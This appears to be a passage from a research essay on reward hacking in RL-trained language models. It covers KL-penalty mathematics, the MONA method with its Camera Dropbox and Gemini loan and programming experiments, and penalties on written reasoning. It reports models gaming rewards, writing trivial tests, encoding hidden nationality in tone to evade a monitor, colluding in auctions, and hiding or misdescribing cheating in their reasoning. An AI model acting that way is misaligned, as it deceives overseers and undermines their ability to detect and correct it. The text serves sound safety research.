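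Catching all 30 shows that the checks work on the kinds of bug Li and colleagues thought of. They added the playability test only after a negotiation game had passed the earlier tests, even though sensible players would never trade in it and would always draw. They also read the code of ten accepted games and found that eight matched their rules exactly. One of the other two rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. If the winner changed equally rarely in the replays, 60 replays would have only about a 3.5% chance of revealing the mismatch. If both models misread a rule in the same way, no number of replays would reveal the mistake.

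These checks bring a game's code closer to its written rules. They can't help when a model follows the rules and still defeats the purpose of the game, as when a crewmate in Among Us wins a vote with invented evidence. Training against varied opponents doesn't help in such cases either, unless some of them can recognize the trick.

### What a KL penalty does to cheating

Designers can also change the objective, usually by adding a KL penalty. The penalty's ideal effect has an exact formula. Treat each complete game y as a single choice, with probability π₀(y) under the starting model and reward R(y). Training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

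Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

and add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier, a constant λ that enforces the condition on the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

R(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

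where Z is the total of π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all games, so that the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each game by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for multi-step episodes. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

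Suppose a model wins 4.9% of its games fairly, wins 0.1% by cheating and loses the other 95%. A win earns 1 and a loss 0. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of every won game by exp(10), or about 22,026, and leaves the losses as they were before rescaling. The three weights are then 1,079.3 for fair wins, 22.0 for cheated wins and 0.95 for losses. Dividing each by their sum gives the last row of this table, and the rows above it use weaker rewards relative to the penalty:

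| Penalty | Fair wins | Cheated wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.9% | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| β = 1 | 12.3% | 0.25% | 87.5% |
| β = 0.2 | 86.9% | 1.77% | 11.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 97.9% | 2.00% | 0.1% |

The model now wins 99.9% of its games and cheats in 2% of them, 20 times as often as before. Every row has 49 fair wins for each cheated one. Both kinds of win earn the same reward, so the penalty preserves this ratio at every value of β.

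The result of training therefore depends on the starting model's ratio of fair wins to cheated wins. If the game were harder and the starting model won only 0.01% of games fairly, with cheating still at 0.1%, the same training would produce a model that cheats in 87% of games. Removing cheated wins from the examples used for imitation improves the starting ratio. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the prompt may also improve it, since this made models cheat less in tests. A prompt that permits cheating, in the hope of keeping it from spreading to other tasks, could make the ratio worse.

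Designers can also improve the ratio by withholding the reward from cheated wins that they detect. Suppose a check catches nine in ten. If its misses are random, every cheat has an expected reward of 0.1, and cheating falls to about one game in 400,000. But if it always misses the same kind of cheat, that kind keeps its full reward, ends up in 0.2% of games, and makes up nearly all the cheating that remains.

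### Where the formula fails

The example assumes that a model can choose a whole game, including the opponent's replies and the cards dealt, but a real player chooses only its own moves. In the earlier calculation of how an exploit spreads, the exploit won more often than fair play, so it could become more common despite a KL penalty. The ratio of cheating to fair play stays fixed only if both win equally often.

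Small differences in reward also matter. If fair wins take longer, a length penalty might reduce their reward to 0.9 while a cheated win still earns 1. With β = 0.1, the odds of cheating would then grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7.

Real training may not reach the solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a single successful outcome even when others are just as good. It also argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this push and needs careful tuning. A model could therefore end up almost always playing fair or almost always cheating, depending on which became more common early in training.

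Strengthening the penalty can hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a KL penalty with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters. With β = 0.3 on the MathIR task, the penalised model had a 20.7% chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, compared with 81.6% for rehearsal. On PantryPlan, the same penalty did slightly better than rehearsal, at 82.5% against 79.7%. A designer can't tell in advance which task a new game will resemble.

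In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that how far a model has moved from its starting point has no direct connection to how dangerous its behaviour is or how hard it is to supervise. An unusual chess opening and an unusual way of editing the stored board can receive the same penalty.

### Rewarding moves before the result is known

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose changing how far ahead training looks. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary for the exploit and neither is enough alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for an action at step i includes the rewards that follow it:

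r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

An action that looks pointless can therefore earn credit for making a later exploit possible. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts off the later rewards and gives the action only

r_i + a_i

where a_i is the approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The overseer looks ahead, but makes the judgement without seeing what the action leads to. In chess, a coach might approve of a move because it develops a piece, whether or not the model goes on to win.

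In Camera Dropbox, a small grid puzzle, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box. But an agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the blocking move with the second box. Under MONA, that move loses 0.01 and earns no approval, so the agent has no reason to learn it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in data Google DeepMind released from this experiment, agents blocked the camera 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. The MONA agents did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

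Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. A separate model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs were better.

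In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions got much worse, which shows that they depended on the hidden information. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

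Both methods received the same rewards in these two tasks, so the improvement came from cutting off later rewards rather than from better supervision. Scoring every step is not enough if earlier steps are still rewarded for the final result. The tasks are artificial, though. To leave room for improvement in the programming task, the researchers first told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

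### What MONA costs and what it misses

The approval must not depend on what happened afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and using its score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Some of the labels Ye and colleagues used in Werewolf would have the same weakness, because they were based on the vote that followed each speech.

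This restriction limits how well a model can play. In theory, if the approval for each move equals the result a perfect player could expect after it, MONA also produces perfect play. If the approval equals the result a human expert could expect, the model plays at least as well as the expert. But the model can't easily learn a plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that top players first took for a blunder but that helped it win. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

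In Go, where winning is exactly what the designers want, that gives up a lot for little benefit. It is more worthwhile in a negotiation, where a surprising way to win may also be unacceptable. Designers can try a compromise by counting rewards a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, looking further ahead helped the agent when the approval was noisy, but made it more likely to block the camera. Designers can also keep the win rate as a separate check on whether the approved moves work.

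In practice, overseers will be imperfect. Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with predictions from a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so too little training may explain most of the shortfall. Because the agent could hardly do the task, the fact that it never blocked the camera is also weak evidence that the method is safe.

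MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. A false accusation in Werewolf is a single message, so the overseer has to recognise it as false. If the overseer is easy to fool, the model still has an incentive to fool them within a single step.

There is also no good evidence yet about MONA in games with two learning players. Farquhar and colleagues tested a series of auctions in which two models could earn more by taking turns winning at very low prices. They expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it. The models experimented with collusion, for example by hinting that they would not push hard in a round, but under both methods they settled on bidding up to their limits, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would have prevented collusion.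 Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose exploits they think developers can usually detect and patch.

### Penalising what a model writes about cheating

Designers often detect exploits by reading a model's written reasoning, and penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut can make exploits harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

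The 61% refers to how often words related to cheating appeared in the model's reasoning, not how often it cheated. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If cheating rose by the same amount, the number of silent cheats roughly quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that cheating was declining.

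In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the first run. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the rise in cheating, since training on a flawed reward can increase cheating by itself. Both runs were small, and neither was used to train a model that Google released.

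A KL penalty may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with one still learned to cheat, but their reasoning falsely described solving the problem. The formula suggests a reason. The penalty applies to the whole text, including the reasoning, and the starting model usually writes about honest attempts. Cheating while describing an honest attempt therefore departs less from the starting model's text than cheating and discussing it, so it is penalised less. Models trained without the penalty showed more bad behaviour on other tasks, so leaving it out was not clearly better.

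A model can also learn to hide its reasoning even when it isn't penalized for revealing it. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's score by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of the summary and conveyed it through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The opposite approach, verbalization fine-tuning, trains models to acknowledge reward hacking in their reasoning. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights july 25*, it cut undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. This makes cheating visible but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If designers then penalised every admission, they would again be training the model to hide its cheating.
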